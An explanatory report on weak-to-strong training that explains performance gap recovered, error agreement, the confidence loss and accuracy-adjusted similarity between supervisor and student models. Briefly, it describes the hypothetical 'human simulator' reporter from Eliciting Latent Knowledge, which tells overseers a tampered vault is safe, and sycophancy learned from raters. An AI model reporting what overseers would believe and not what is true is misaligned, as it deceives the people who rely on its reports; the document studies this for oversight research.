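# Measuring how predictable a weak supervisor's errors are to a strong student model

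## Weak-to-strong training and what makes a supervisor's error predictable

Weak-to-strong training means training a capable machine learning model on labels from a less capable one. AI safety researchers study it because they expect that some human feedback will be wrong if AI systems come to do work that humans cannot fully check. In the experiments, a small model, the weak supervisor, stands in for the human, and a larger one, the strong student, stands in for the advanced system. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) ran such experiments at OpenAI for *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* and found that students were usually more accurate than their supervisors.

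That result needs explaining, since training rewards the student for matching the supervisor's labels, right or wrong. The student can learn the intended task, or it can learn to imitate the supervisor, including its mistakes. Which one it learns depends partly on how well it can predict those mistakes.

### How the experiment works

The experimenters start with a task with known correct answers (the ground truth), such as deciding whether a proposed answer to a science question is correct. To make the weak supervisor, they take a small language model already pretrained on large amounts of text and fine-tune it on part of the data with the correct labels. The supervisor then labels another part of the data that it has not seen, because a model often does better on examples it trained on, and its labels for those would contain too few of its ordinary mistakes. A weak label may be hard (a class,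 such as "correct") or soft (a probability, such as 0.7).

Next the experimenters fine-tune a larger pretrained model, the strong student, on the weak labels alone. They train another copy of the same large model on correct labels to serve as the strong ceiling, an estimate of what the student could achieve with good supervision. They then score the supervisor, student and ceiling against the ground truth on the same held-out examples. The experiments use tasks that people can already check, because nobody could score the student or train a ceiling on a task beyond human judgement.

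Burns and colleagues express the outcome as performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student accuracy − supervisor accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − supervisor accuracy)

A PGR of 0 means that the student did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means that it did as well as it would have with correct labels. In one of the paper's smaller experiments, the supervisor was AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that classified 56.6% of the test images correctly. The student was a simple classifier on top of features from DINO, a method that learns from unlabeled images. It reached 60.7% after training on AlexNet's labels and 63.7% after training on correct ones. The student therefore improved on AlexNet by 4.1 points out of a possible 7.1, a PGR of about 0.58.

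PGR can fall even when student accuracy rises. With a larger DINO model, the student did better, at 64.2%, but the ceiling rose to 74.9% and the PGR fell to about 0.42. PGR is also more sensitive to student accuracy when the gap between the weak supervisor and the ceiling is small. One extra percentage point of student accuracy adds 0.14 to the PGR with the smaller DINO model and 0.05 with the larger.

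Performance gap recovered (PGR) depends on the models and data used to measure it. On standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model. When the task was to predict which chatbot replies people prefer, students usually recovered only about a tenth. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two people spent a week on methods for training a 4-billion-parameter student from a 0.5-billion-parameter teacher and reached a PGR of 0.23. A group of Claude agents then reached 0.97. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, that gain disappeared in production.

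PGR also doesn't show where the student's remaining errors come from. Suppose a supervisor is wrong on 200 of 1,000 test items and its student is wrong on 150. All 150 could be mistakes the supervisor also made, or only 50 could be, with the other 100 on items the supervisor got right. The student's accuracy, and therefore the PGR, is the same in both cases, but in the first the student looks far more like an imitator.

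### Why the best fit is not the best answer

The same supervisor labels 800 of every 1,000 items correctly. A student that always gave the true answer would disagree with the other 200 labels and incur a training loss on each. A student that copied the supervisor exactly would disagree with none, so it would do better on the training objective even though its accuracy would be 80% rather than 100%.

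EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiments with openly available models, concluded that weak-to-strong generalization depends on the student not being too good at lowering its loss. A student that imitates its supervisor perfectly gets a PGR of exactly 0. Such imitation differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorises individual training examples. PGR is measured on a separate test set, so a student that scores near 0 has learned something general about how its supervisor labels things.

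In principle, more training data makes the student imitate the supervisor more closely, errors included. Burns and colleagues expect that a student that simply fits the weak labels would imitate the supervisor perfectly if it had infinite data. *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence* (2025) uses information theory to reach a similar limit, in which the student's performance approaches the supervisor's unless something constrains the training. There is also some sign of this in practice. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites large studies of distillation (training one model on another's outputs) in which the student's advantage eventually collapsed as the number of teacher-labelled examples grew.

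Real students train briefly on limited data, and pretraining may already have given them a good grasp of the intended task, so that a few labels are enough to bring it out. EleutherAI compares this to a prior belief. The weak labels are stronger evidence for the supervisor's rough heuristics than for the truth, but the student starts with a higher prior on the truth. Whether that prior outweighs the evidence from the labels depends on how easily the student can find a pattern in the supervisor's errors.

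### Random flips, simple rules and small-model mistakes

Let q be the probability that a weak label is wrong, given everything the student can extract from the input. Suppose the task has two classes and the student can work out the true answer. The student with the lowest possible loss then gives the true answer where q is below one half and the supervisor's wrong answer where q is above it. Two supervisors with the same accuracy can therefore produce very different students, depending on how their errors are distributed across the inputs.

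At one extreme, the supervisor's labels are the correct labels with a random 20% flipped. The inputs give no information about which labels are wrong, so q is 0.2 everywhere. The student's best prediction gives the true class a probability of 0.8 on every item, so it is always correct if it picks the most probable class. It could memorise the flipped labels in its training set, but that would not help it predict flips on new examples.

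Now suppose the same number of wrong labels all fall on the longest inputs. Burns and colleagues built labels of this kind, with the same error rate as a real weak model. Here q is 1 for long inputs and 0 for the rest. A student can fit every label with a short rule: answer truthfully, but reverse the answer if the input is long. This error is systematic, meaning that it follows a pattern in the input, and almost any language model can learn a pattern based on length.

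The mistakes of a small language model fall somewhere between these. Some follow a recognisable pattern. For example, a small sentiment classifier that relies on single words may call a review negative whenever it contains "bad", even if the phrase is "not bad at all". Others come from accidents of the model's weights and training data. Even these are repeatable if the model does not sample its answers, because it then gives the same label to the same input every time. A student with unlimited capacity and unlimited examples could therefore predict them all, but a real student, with some thousands of examples and no access to the small model's internals, may be unable to distinguish many of them from noise.

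For the same reason, an error can be predictable to one student and effectively random to another. Suppose a supervisor makes errors when its tokenizer, the component that cuts text into pieces, splits an important word in an odd place. A student with the same tokenizer receives the same odd split in its input and can learn to predict the error from it. If a student has a different tokenizer that keeps the word whole, it can't predict these errors, and q stays low, unless it has enough examples to learn the affected words one by one.

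Burns and colleagues hold that the structure of a supervisor's errors means little unless the student is specified. They conjecture that if two students are equally good at the real task, the one better at imitating the labels will generalize worse. Theoretical work also suggests that the effect of errors depends on the student. According to *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the errors that hold a student back are those that the student's main internal representations capture and the supervisor's do not. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give a small mathematical example with two cases. The supervisors' average squared error is 5 in both, but the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The cases differ only in whether the largest part of the supervisors' error lies outside what the student can represent.

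Human supervisors probably make many systematic errors. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, point to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. If raters favour answers that agree with them, then "agree with the user" is a simple rule that accounts for a large share of the ratings, and the model will tend to learn it during training.

### The human simulator and imitation saliency

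The worry about imitation is older than these experiments. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system predicts what the vault's camera will show if the system carries out a given plan. Another part, the reporter, answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter by watching videos and supplying the answers.

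This training could produce two different reporters. The "direct translator" answers from what the prediction model has inferred about the vault. The "human simulator" predicts what a person would conclude from the video and gives that as its answer. As long as people judge correctly, the two reporters give the same answers and nobody can tell which one was trained. But if the diamond is gone and someone has tampered with the camera so well that a viewer would notice nothing, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

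When a person mislabels a training example, the simulator matches the wrong label and the direct translator does not, so the simulator has the lower loss and training favors it. The simulator can copy any systematic error in this way.

Christiano and colleagues still treated labelling errors as the lesser obstacle. They saw several promising ways to make such errors rare, and they argued that a training method that found the honest reporter from perfect data would also find it from data with a sufficiently small number of errors. They considered it a bigger problem that even perfect labels do not separate the two reporters. In weak-to-strong experiments, errors are common (AlexNet, in the example above, was wrong on more than four images in ten), so it matters a great deal whether the student can copy them.

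To copy people, a model needs a good internal account of how people judge. Christiano and colleagues note that a system needs such an account anyway to predict the world well, and that the reporter could plausibly reuse it. Burns and colleagues describe a related difference between their experiments and future training, a problem they call imitation saliency. Future models will likely have salient representations of human behaviour, meaning ones prominent enough for a little training to bring them into use. Today's students may have no comparable representation of the small language model that supervises them, because nobody pretrained them to predict one. Imitation may therefore be easier to avoid in the laboratory than with human supervisors, and the PGRs measured so far may overestimate what human supervisors will achieve.

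The size of this effect is a guess. The contrast may also be fading, since newer pretraining data contains a good deal of text that language models wrote, and a student may have already been trained on text with habits like its supervisor's. But the effect does limit what one can infer from a single pair of models. Even if GPT-4 cannot predict most of a small model's mistakes, a later system may still be able to predict human mistakes.

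### The measures

Researchers can measure how predictable a supervisor's errors are to a given student in three main ways. They can measure error agreement, which is how often the trained student gives the same wrong answer as the supervisor on held-out items that the supervisor labeled incorrectly. They can fit a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the weak label, or whether it is wrong, from a model's activations (the numbers its network computes as it processes an input). Or they can measure misfit, the student's remaining loss against the weak labels after it has finished training on them.

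## OpenAI's 2023 measurements of agreement on supervisor mistakes across student sizes

Error agreement is the simplest of the three measures because it requires only the correct answer, the supervisor's answer and the student's answer for each test item. Burns and colleagues measured it in 2023 across a wide range of student sizes and were surprised to find that larger students repeated fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did.

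### Models, tasks and results

The supervisors and students were base models from the GPT-4 family, meaning they had been pretrained but not trained further as chat assistants. The largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. The results describe one generation of models, and much stronger models exist now.

Most of the tasks came from 22 public language datasets on subjects such as ethics, commonsense reasoning and sentiment. Burns and colleagues turned each dataset into yes-or-no items. For example, a science question with several candidate answers became one item for each candidate. They balanced the two classes, so guessing would score 50%. The reward modeling task also had two possible answers, because the model predicted which of two chatbot replies a person preferred. The chess task had many more possible answers, because the model had to produce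 the best first move in a puzzle and could write down any move.

The researchers kept both the supervisor's labels and the correct labels for the test items. They could then calculate agreement, the share of test items on which student and supervisor gave the same answer. For the language datasets and the reward modeling task, they also calculated agreement separately for items the supervisor got right and items it got wrong.

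Students trained with ordinary fine-tuning had high agreement with their supervisors on every kind of task and at every model size, often noticeably higher than the supervisors' own accuracy. Agreement fell as the students got larger, especially on items the supervisors got wrong. Burns and colleagues plot these rates as curves and do not state the percentages.

OpenAI's 2023 paper describes this fall in agreement as inverse scaling, a term for results that get worse as models get larger. Larger students fit the supervisor's wrong labels less closely, even though training rewarded them for fitting those labels. The same trend appeared in cross-entropy, a loss that depends on the student's probabilities and not only on its final answer. This makes it less likely that the larger students were merely switching answers on items where they were almost undecided.

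The paper is inconsistent about early stopping (ending training before its scheduled finish). The main text gives its absence as one reason the result is surprising, but according to the appendix, the researchers stopped training early on the language datasets, at the point where the student best matched the weak labels on a validation set. This probably doesn't undermine the result, because stopping at the best match to the supervisor favors agreement, and the reward modeling students, which had no early stopping, showed similar trends.

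### The arithmetic of agreement with two possible answers

When a task has only two answers, agreement and accuracy are closely linked. Let p be the supervisor's accuracy. Let a_r be the student's agreement with the supervisor on items the supervisor got right, and a_w its agreement on items the supervisor got wrong, which is the error agreement. On a supervisor-right item, a student that agrees is correct. On a supervisor-wrong item, a student that disagrees is correct, because only one other answer exists. So:

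student accuracy = p·a_r + (1 − p)(1 − a_w)

total agreement = p·a_r + (1 − p)·a_w

Suppose a supervisor answers 700 of 1,000 test items correctly, so p is 0.7. A smaller student has a_r = 0.92 and a_w = 0.6, and a larger one has a_r = 0.94 and a_w = 0.4. These figures are invented but follow the pattern that Burns and colleagues found.

| | Smaller student | Larger student |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor right, student right | 644 | 658 |
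| Supervisor right, student wrong (fresh errors) | 56 | 42 |
| Supervisor wrong, student wrong (shared errors) | 180 | 120 |
| Supervisor wrong, student right (corrections) | 120 | 180 |
| Student accuracy | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| Total agreement | 82.4% | 77.8% |

Subtracting p from total agreement gives (1 − p)·a_w − p(1 − a_r), the fraction of examples with shared errors minus the fraction with fresh errors. Agreement is therefore higher than the supervisor's accuracy exactly when the student shares more errors with the supervisor than it makes on its own. Both students in the table do, with 180 shared errors and 56 fresh ones for the smaller student, and 120 and 42 for the larger.

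Burns and colleagues take agreement above supervisor accuracy as a sign that the student imitates some of the supervisor's errors, but agreement can be that high without imitation. A student that never saw a weak label might make 200 errors on the same test, with 130 of them on the 300 items the supervisor missed, because those items are harder. The two models would then agree on 760 items, the 630 both got right and the 130 both got wrong, which is more than the 700 the supervisor got right. High agreement does show that the two models' errors are not independent, since independent errors would put agreement below supervisor accuracy whenever both models are right more than half the time.

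Subtracting student accuracy from total agreement gives (1 − p)(2·a_w − 1). This is negative exactly when a_w is below one half, which means the student matches the true labels more often than the supervisor's labels it trained on. In the table, the larger student repeats only 40% of the supervisor's mistakes, so its agreement (77.8%) is lower than its accuracy (83.8%).

The same subtraction can be turned around to find the error agreement when a study reports only totals:

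a_w = 1/2 + (total agreement − student accuracy) / (2(1 − p))

For the smaller student this gives 0.5 + 0.06/0.6 = 0.6, as it should. The formula works for each two-answer task separately, but it can fail for medians across many datasets, which Burns and colleagues use to summarize accuracy on the language tasks.

### Why error agreement can fall without less copying

With two possible answers, error agreement is simply the student's error rate on supervisor-wrong items.

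Error agreement falls with student size, which means that larger students are more often right where a small model is wrong. This is expected of larger models however they were trained, because a large model trained on correct labels would also solve many of the items that a small one gets wrong. The fall may come from less copying, greater competence, or both, and the curves alone do not separate them. Determining whether a larger student copied less requires knowing how often it would have been wrong on those items anyway, and the agreement plots include no curve for the strong ceiling.

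Comparisons across supervisors are even harder to interpret. With one supervisor, every student is measured on the same items the supervisor got wrong, so differences in error agreement come from the students. A better supervisor makes fewer mistakes, and those mistakes are probably on harder items. A student could have higher error agreement with the better supervisor simply because those items are hard for the student too.

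### Tasks with many possible answers

When a question has more than two possible answers, a student can disagree with a wrong label and still be wrong. If c is the share of supervisor-wrong items that the student answers correctly, student accuracy is p·a_r + (1 − p)·c, where c can range from 0 to 1 − a_w. The smaller student in the table disagrees with the supervisor on 120 supervisor-wrong items. If it answers 70 of them correctly and gives a different wrong answer on the other 50, its accuracy is 71.4% instead of 76.4%, while total agreement is still 82.4%.

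Agreement still exceeds p when shared errors outnumber fresh ones, provided that a shared error means the same wrong answer. Agreement now falls below accuracy when a_w is less than c, rather than less than one half. The totals also no longer determine a_w.

Agreement on mistakes can be more informative when a question has many possible answers. If two models both get a yes-or-no question wrong, they must have given the same answer. In chess, they usually have dozens of other moves to choose from, so choosing the same wrong move is better evidence that they have something in common. It does not prove that the student copied the supervisor, because both might have chosen an obvious but mistaken capture independently.

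In chess, agreement with the supervisor fell as students grew, much as it did on the other tasks, though Burns and colleagues report only total agreement for chess. With the smallest supervisors, student accuracy stayed roughly flat as size increased, so falling agreement does not necessarily mean better answers. Some students with much weaker supervisors even did worse than the same pretrained model without fine-tuning, so the weak labels must have done some harm.

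### The confidence loss

Burns and colleagues also tried to reduce imitation directly. They added a term to the training loss that rewards the student for confidence in its own current answer, even where that answer contradicts the weak label:

L = (1 − α)·CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α·CE(f(x), f̂(x))

CE is cross-entropy, f(x) is the student's probability of "yes" on input x, f_w(x) is the supervisor's, and f̂(x) is the student's prediction rounded to 0 or 1. The weight α sets how much the rounded prediction counts. It rises from 0 over the first fifth of training to a maximum of 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest.

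The formula is equivalent to ordinary training on a blended label, (1 − α)·f_w(x) + α·f̂(x). Suppose the right answer is "yes", and the supervisor gives it a probability of 0.2 while the student gives it 0.7. Training on the supervisor's label alone pulls the student toward the supervisor's mistake. If the student's 0.7 rounds to 1, then with α at 0.75 the blended label is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.8, and the student moves further toward the right answer. With α at 0.5 the blended label is 0.6, which still favors "yes".

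At full strength, the term therefore favors the student's current prediction over almost any weak label. The gradual start matters because the student has to learn the task from the weak labels before its own predictions take over. If the student has already learned a supervisor mistake when α reaches its maximum, the term reinforces that mistake. This may partly explain why smaller students did slightly worse with the confidence loss than without it.

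A student could also satisfy the confidence term by answering "yes" to everything. To prevent this, Burns and colleagues set the rounding threshold for each batch of examples so that exactly half of the student's predictions became 1. This relies on knowing that the classes are balanced, which would not be known for every task. They report that the balancing had little or no effect in most cases but made a significant difference in a few.

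The confidence loss lowered total agreement considerably, mostly by lowering agreement on items the supervisor got wrong (a_w). In a handful of settings, agreement fell below the student's own accuracy. On a two-answer task, this means a_w was below one half, so the student was right on most of the items its supervisor had missed. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%.

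Comparing students trained with and without the confidence loss gives better evidence of imitation than comparing students of different sizes, because the pretrained model is the same. If a student gives the right answer with the confidence loss and repeats the supervisor's mistake without it, the model was able to get the item right, and ordinary training on the weak labels kept it from doing so. The balancing gives the student information that the weak labels may not contain, but its effect was usually too small to account for a gain of this size.

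The benefit of the confidence loss depends on the gap between the student and the supervisor. EleutherAI tested the loss with Llama 3 8B as the student and Qwen1.5 0.5B as the supervisor, a much smaller gap than OpenAI's largest. The confidence loss did better than ordinary cross-entropy on 16 of 21 datasets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.135 on a paired t-test). EleutherAI estimated that OpenAI's results also showed little effect in this range of sizes. EleutherAI compared performance and did not measure agreement separately for cases where the supervisor was right and cases where it was wrong.

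### Later measurements

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated OpenAI's split between supervisor-right and supervisor-wrong items across a range of student sizes. The closest are two papers on related questions. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) covers 12 pairs of open models, with supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters and students of 7 to 9 billion, but it measures how similar the two models are before the student trains on weak labels. Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, examine strong models that become confidently wrong in the weak teacher's blind spots, which are items where the supervisor is wrong and the student's own probabilities don't indicate an error.

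In an earlier study, *Explanation, Debate, Align*, Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama (2024) report total agreement for students from small to large. As student size increased, agreement barely changed with ordinary fine-tuning, going from 0.90 to 0.87. It fell from 0.89 to 0.80 with the confidence loss, and from 0.88 to 0.75 with bootstrapping, which passes labels up through a chain of intermediate models. They conclude that without extra techniques, larger models tend to mimic the supervisor more closely.

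Their figures don't support that conclusion, since even the ordinary students agreed slightly less as they grew. Total agreement also doesn't show how many of the supervisor's mistakes a student repeats. Suppose the supervisor is right on 700 of 1,000 yes-or-no items, and a small student agrees with it on 680 of those and on 220 of the 300 it gets wrong. Total agreement is 0.90. A large student could reach 0.87 by agreeing on 695 and 175, which would lower error agreement from 73% to 58% and raise accuracy from 76% to 82%. It could also reach 0.87 by agreeing on 650 and 220, which would leave error agreement at 73% and lower accuracy to 73%.

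The study is also weak as independent confirmation. Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama describe students from the same GPT-4 family and range of compute as OpenAI's, and report the same increase in median PGR, from about 25% to nearly 80%. They say they tested two kinds of task but give results for three. It is safer to treat OpenAI's split as a single result that nobody has clearly reproduced.

### Whether a supervisor's errors are hard to fit

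Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may have trouble fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least when there is little fine-tuning data. They point to similar observations in distillation, which usually aims to make a small model behave like a large one. Failing to match the teacher is a defect in that setting, but it can be an advantage in weak-to-strong training.

Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, studied how closely students match their teachers. In an easy case, they trained a small network on only 200 images of handwritten digits, which gave it an accuracy of about 85%, and then trained an identical network on its outputs for hundreds of thousands of images. The student gave the same answer as the teacher on more than 99% of test images, so it had learned nearly all of the teacher's mistakes.

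The result was very different on a harder image task with 100 classes, where test agreement stayed below 80% even with the largest training set. The student again had the same architecture as its teacher, so it could represent everything the teacher did. With a small training set, the student was more accurate than its teacher. With more data, it agreed with its teacher more but became less accurate. The same conflict between fit and accuracy appears in weak-to-strong training.

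The students did not match their teachers even on the training data. In one experiment, agreement on that data was 79% after 300 passes over it and only 83% after 5,000. Stanton and colleagues then started the student from a blend of random weights and the teacher's weights. When the teacher's weights made up a quarter or less of the blend, the student still matched the teacher poorly, but at three-eighths, agreement reached almost 100%. A closely matching solution therefore existed, but the training procedure could not reach it from a distant starting point.

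A general difficulty in copying other networks helps explain why agreement is not total, but not why it should fall as students grow. When Stanton and colleagues increased the student's capacity, its agreement with the teacher hardly changed. Their main experiments also used image networks that started from random weights, while OpenAI's students began with extensive pretraining. Pretraining gives a student its own way of solving the task, and a larger student's way is usually better, which explains the trend with size more naturally.

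Stanton and colleagues also warn against using agreement alone to measure copying. If three independently trained models have accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%, the 55% model can agree with the 95% model on at most 60% of items, while the 75% model must agree with it on at least 70%, even though neither learned from it. As a control, the researchers trained another student in the same way on a different teacher and measured its agreement with the original teacher. It often agreed with the original teacher nearly as much as the student trained on that teacher's outputs did. In those cases, most of the agreement came from the task and the training method rather than the particular teacher.

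A student can also differ from its teacher in confidence without changing any answers. *On student-teacher deviations in distillation* (2023) reports that in most settings students exaggerated their teachers' confidence, even on training data. A student that assigns 0.9 to an answer where its teacher assigned 0.7 has a higher cross-entropy against the soft label, but its agreement is the same, so it is useful to look at both measures, as Burns and colleagues did. Exaggerated confidence could produce their cross-entropy trend but not the fall in agreement.

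How hard it is for a student to fit its supervisor's errors depends heavily on the amount of data. In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), where the teacher-labelled data ranged from 8 billion to 512 billion tokens (pieces of text), students larger than their teachers eventually lost their advantage. OpenAI's fine-tuning sets were far smaller, with 50,000 puzzles for each chess student. In the simplified mathematical model in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the outcome also depends on both the number of weak labels and the width of the student. The decline OpenAI observed may therefore hold only for small fine-tuning sets, and a larger student with far more weak labels might repeat more of the supervisor's errors.

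### Varying pretraining instead of size

A larger model has more parameters than a smaller one and has usually learned more in pretraining. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) held the number of parameters fixed and varied only the pretraining. Their students were checkpoints saved during the pretraining of two open models, 154 from Pythia-6.9B and 317 from OLMo-7B. The supervisors were 1-billion-parameter models such as Pythia-1B. The tasks were to predict which of two replies was more helpful or more harmless, and each student trained for one pass through the weak labels.

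Students taken from early in pretraining, about the first 15 saved copies of Pythia, showed essentially no weak-to-strong generalization. With further pretraining, student accuracy rose past the supervisor's and eventually levelled off with some fluctuation. The best predictor of success was how well a linear classifier could read the correct answer from the pretrained model's activations. For Pythia on the harmlessness task, this measure accounted for about 90% of the variation in student performance (R² ≈ 0.90), and it predicted performance better than the model's pretraining loss did.

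Yao and colleagues also explain mathematically why the starting point matters. In their model, the student has to find a direction in a high-dimensional space, and pretraining provides a first estimate. From a random start, the student learns almost nothing even with correct labels. If the first estimate is close enough to the true direction, training on weak labels moves the student closer, up to a limit that depends on the supervisor's systematic bias. Better pretraining helps the student reach this limit but doesn't remove the bias from the labels.

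These results support the view that competence accounts for part of OpenAI's trend. A student of constant size can go from worse than its supervisor to better through more pretraining alone, which requires it to correct more of the supervisor's mistakes than it adds of its own. But the experiment was narrower than OpenAI's because Yao and colleagues froze the student's pretrained weights and trained only a linear layer on top, which restricts the kinds of supervisor error the student can learn.

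These results include the students' accuracy but not their error agreement, which could rise before it falls even if accuracy improves throughout. A student that guesses on a two-answer task repeats about half of its supervisor's mistakes. With a little more pretraining, it may learn enough to follow the supervisor's labels, mistakes included, so its error agreement rises above one half. With still more pretraining, it may know the task well enough to correct those mistakes. Comparing each saved student's test answers with its supervisor's would test this without any new training.

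## Separating copied errors from errors the two models share anyway

A student can repeat a supervisor's mistake without having learned it from the supervisor. For example, a small model asked whether Sydney is the capital of Australia may say yes because Sydney is the Australian city that appears most often in its pretraining text, and a larger model may say yes for the same reason. Two models may also share a mistake because their pretraining data contained the same false statement. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer will appear to share an error.

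Error agreement counts both the errors the student copied from the weak supervisor and the errors the two models would share anyway. Separating them requires estimating how often the student would have given the same wrong answers if it had never seen the weak labels.

### How often models share mistakes without copying

Several recent studies compare the mistakes of language models as released, without training one on another's answers. The largest, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), used the multiple-choice answers of 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. For questions that both models in a pair got wrong, it measured how often they chose the same wrong option. On the smaller leaderboard, where every question had three wrong options, the average was 60%, against 33% for random choice. On the larger one, it was 42%, against about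 13%.

Pairs from the same company matched more often, as did pairs with the same base architecture, each by roughly seven percentage points on the larger leaderboard. This matters for weak-to-strong experiments because the supervisor and student often come from one model family, as OpenAI's did. Choosing models from different developers does not guarantee independent errors. Kim and colleagues found two models from different companies that gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although they knew of no public statement that the models were related.

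The rate also varies widely by subject. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, because so many models made the same mistake. In *CGBench* (2025), a benchmark of clinical genetics tasks, models tended to give very different wrong answers, even though on one task they all failed on the same items, roughly three-quarters of the total.

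Some of this matching comes from wrong options that attract nearly every model. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for such options across 38 models and ten benchmarks. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how often two wrong answers to a given question would match. Pairs still shared more errors than this baseline predicted. The average excess was between about 9% and 17% of the largest possible excess, depending on how alike the models' open-ended writing was. The correction is incomplete because the baseline assumes that the two models fail independently, so a question that is hard for every model can still add to the excess.

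On the yes-or-no tasks common in weak-to-strong experiments, the relevant base rate is how often one model is wrong on the items another gets wrong. In the company preprint *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) measured the correlation between models' errors regardless of which wrong answer they gave. Across 15 models, the average correlation was 0.46 on a mixture of easier benchmarks and 0.38 on a harder one.

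A correlation of that size means the models share many errors. If two models are each wrong on 20% of items and their errors have a correlation of 0.46, they are both wrong on 0.2² + 0.46 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 11.4% of items. Each is then wrong on 57% of the other's mistakes, compared with 20% if their errors were independent. An error agreement of 0.57 on a yes-or-no task could therefore occur without copying. Chen's benchmarks were not yes-or-no tasks, so this example only illustrates the scale.

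### A similarity measure that adjusts for accuracy

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, by Shashwat Goel, Joschka Strüber and colleagues, introduces a measure of how similar two models' answers are after allowing for their accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of items even if their errors are unrelated, so raw agreement makes accurate models look alike. The measure, CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), compares observed agreement with the agreement that two independent models of the same accuracy would have:

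CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

The observed agreement, c_obs, is the chance that the two models would give the same answer if each drew an answer at random from its own probabilities. For one item, this is the sum over the options of p₁(option) × p₂(option), and c_obs is the average over all items. The expected agreement is

c_exp = p̄₁·p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂)·m

where p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and m is the average of 1/(number of options − 1). The formula assumes that an independent model spreads its remaining probability evenly over the wrong options. With two options, m is 1.

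Goel and colleagues give an example with two items, each with options A and B. The correct answer is A for the first item and B for the second. One model assigns A probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 on the two items, and the other assigns it 0.7 and 0.6, so both models are right on the first item and wrong on the second.

- Observed agreement is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66 on the first item and 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56 on the second, an average of 0.61.
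- Each model gives the correct option an average probability of 0.55, so expected agreement is 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505.
- CAPA is (0.61 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505) ≈ 0.21.

A CAPA of 0 means that the models agree as often as independent models with their accuracies would, and a positive value means that they agree more often. The chance baseline accounts for the models' accuracies but not for items that are hard or misleading for both. In the earlier example, a model shared 130 of a supervisor's 300 mistakes without seeing its labels. If each model puts all its probability on its chosen answer, observed agreement is 0.76, the agreement expected from their accuracies of 70% and 80% is 0.62, and CAPA is 0.37, even though the model copied nothing.

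Tieman and Markou point out that CAPA also counts agreement on correct answers. It measures how similar two models are overall, whereas error agreement uses only the items the supervisor got wrong.

### Similarity before training and the gain from training

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to predict how much a student would gain from weak labels. They paired four weak models (about 1 to 3 billion parameters) with three strong ones (7 to 9 billion) and trained each of the 12 pairs on 15 yes-or-no language tasks from OpenAI's original set. They used the confidence loss to train the students.

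They measured CAPA between the supervisor and the student before the student trained on any weak labels. They defined the gain as the student's final accuracy minus its initial accuracy. Unlike PGR, this measure does not use the supervisor's accuracy or the ceiling's.

Students gained more on tasks where they had been less similar to their supervisors, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. Goel and colleagues explain this by complementary knowledge, meaning that a supervisor's labels can correct the student where the supervisor is right and the student is wrong. If the two already make the same mistakes, the weak labels contain few corrections. Shared errors can therefore limit weak-to-strong gains even if the student copies no errors from the supervisor.

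The correlation overstates the effect of similarity, though, because a student that is close to guessing before training will have low similarity to any supervisor and also the most room to improve. When the researchers controlled for the difference in accuracy between supervisor and student, the correlation shrank to −0.35. This was still statistically significant, but similarity accounted for only about 12% of the remaining variation, compared with 72% of the variation without the control. Similarity also varied much less between pairs on the same task than between tasks, so the result is weak evidence about whether choosing a less similar supervisor would help on a given task. The researchers had also dropped three weaker supervisors whose labels made some students worse.

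### Error similarity among more capable models

The same paper reports that models' mistakes are becoming more alike as they improve. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy on two multiple-choice benchmarks, then calculated each model's average CAPA with other developers' models in the same group. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy, and more steeply among models fine-tuned to follow instructions. It was only slightly higher on the hardest questions, so Goel and colleagues doubt that difficulty explains the trend. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models were more likely to choose the same wrong answer, even after accounting for company and architecture.

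The trend in the leaderboard studies doesn't necessarily conflict with OpenAI's finding that larger students repeat fewer of their supervisors' mistakes. The leaderboard studies compare models that are all becoming more capable, while OpenAI increased the student's size and kept the same weak supervisor.

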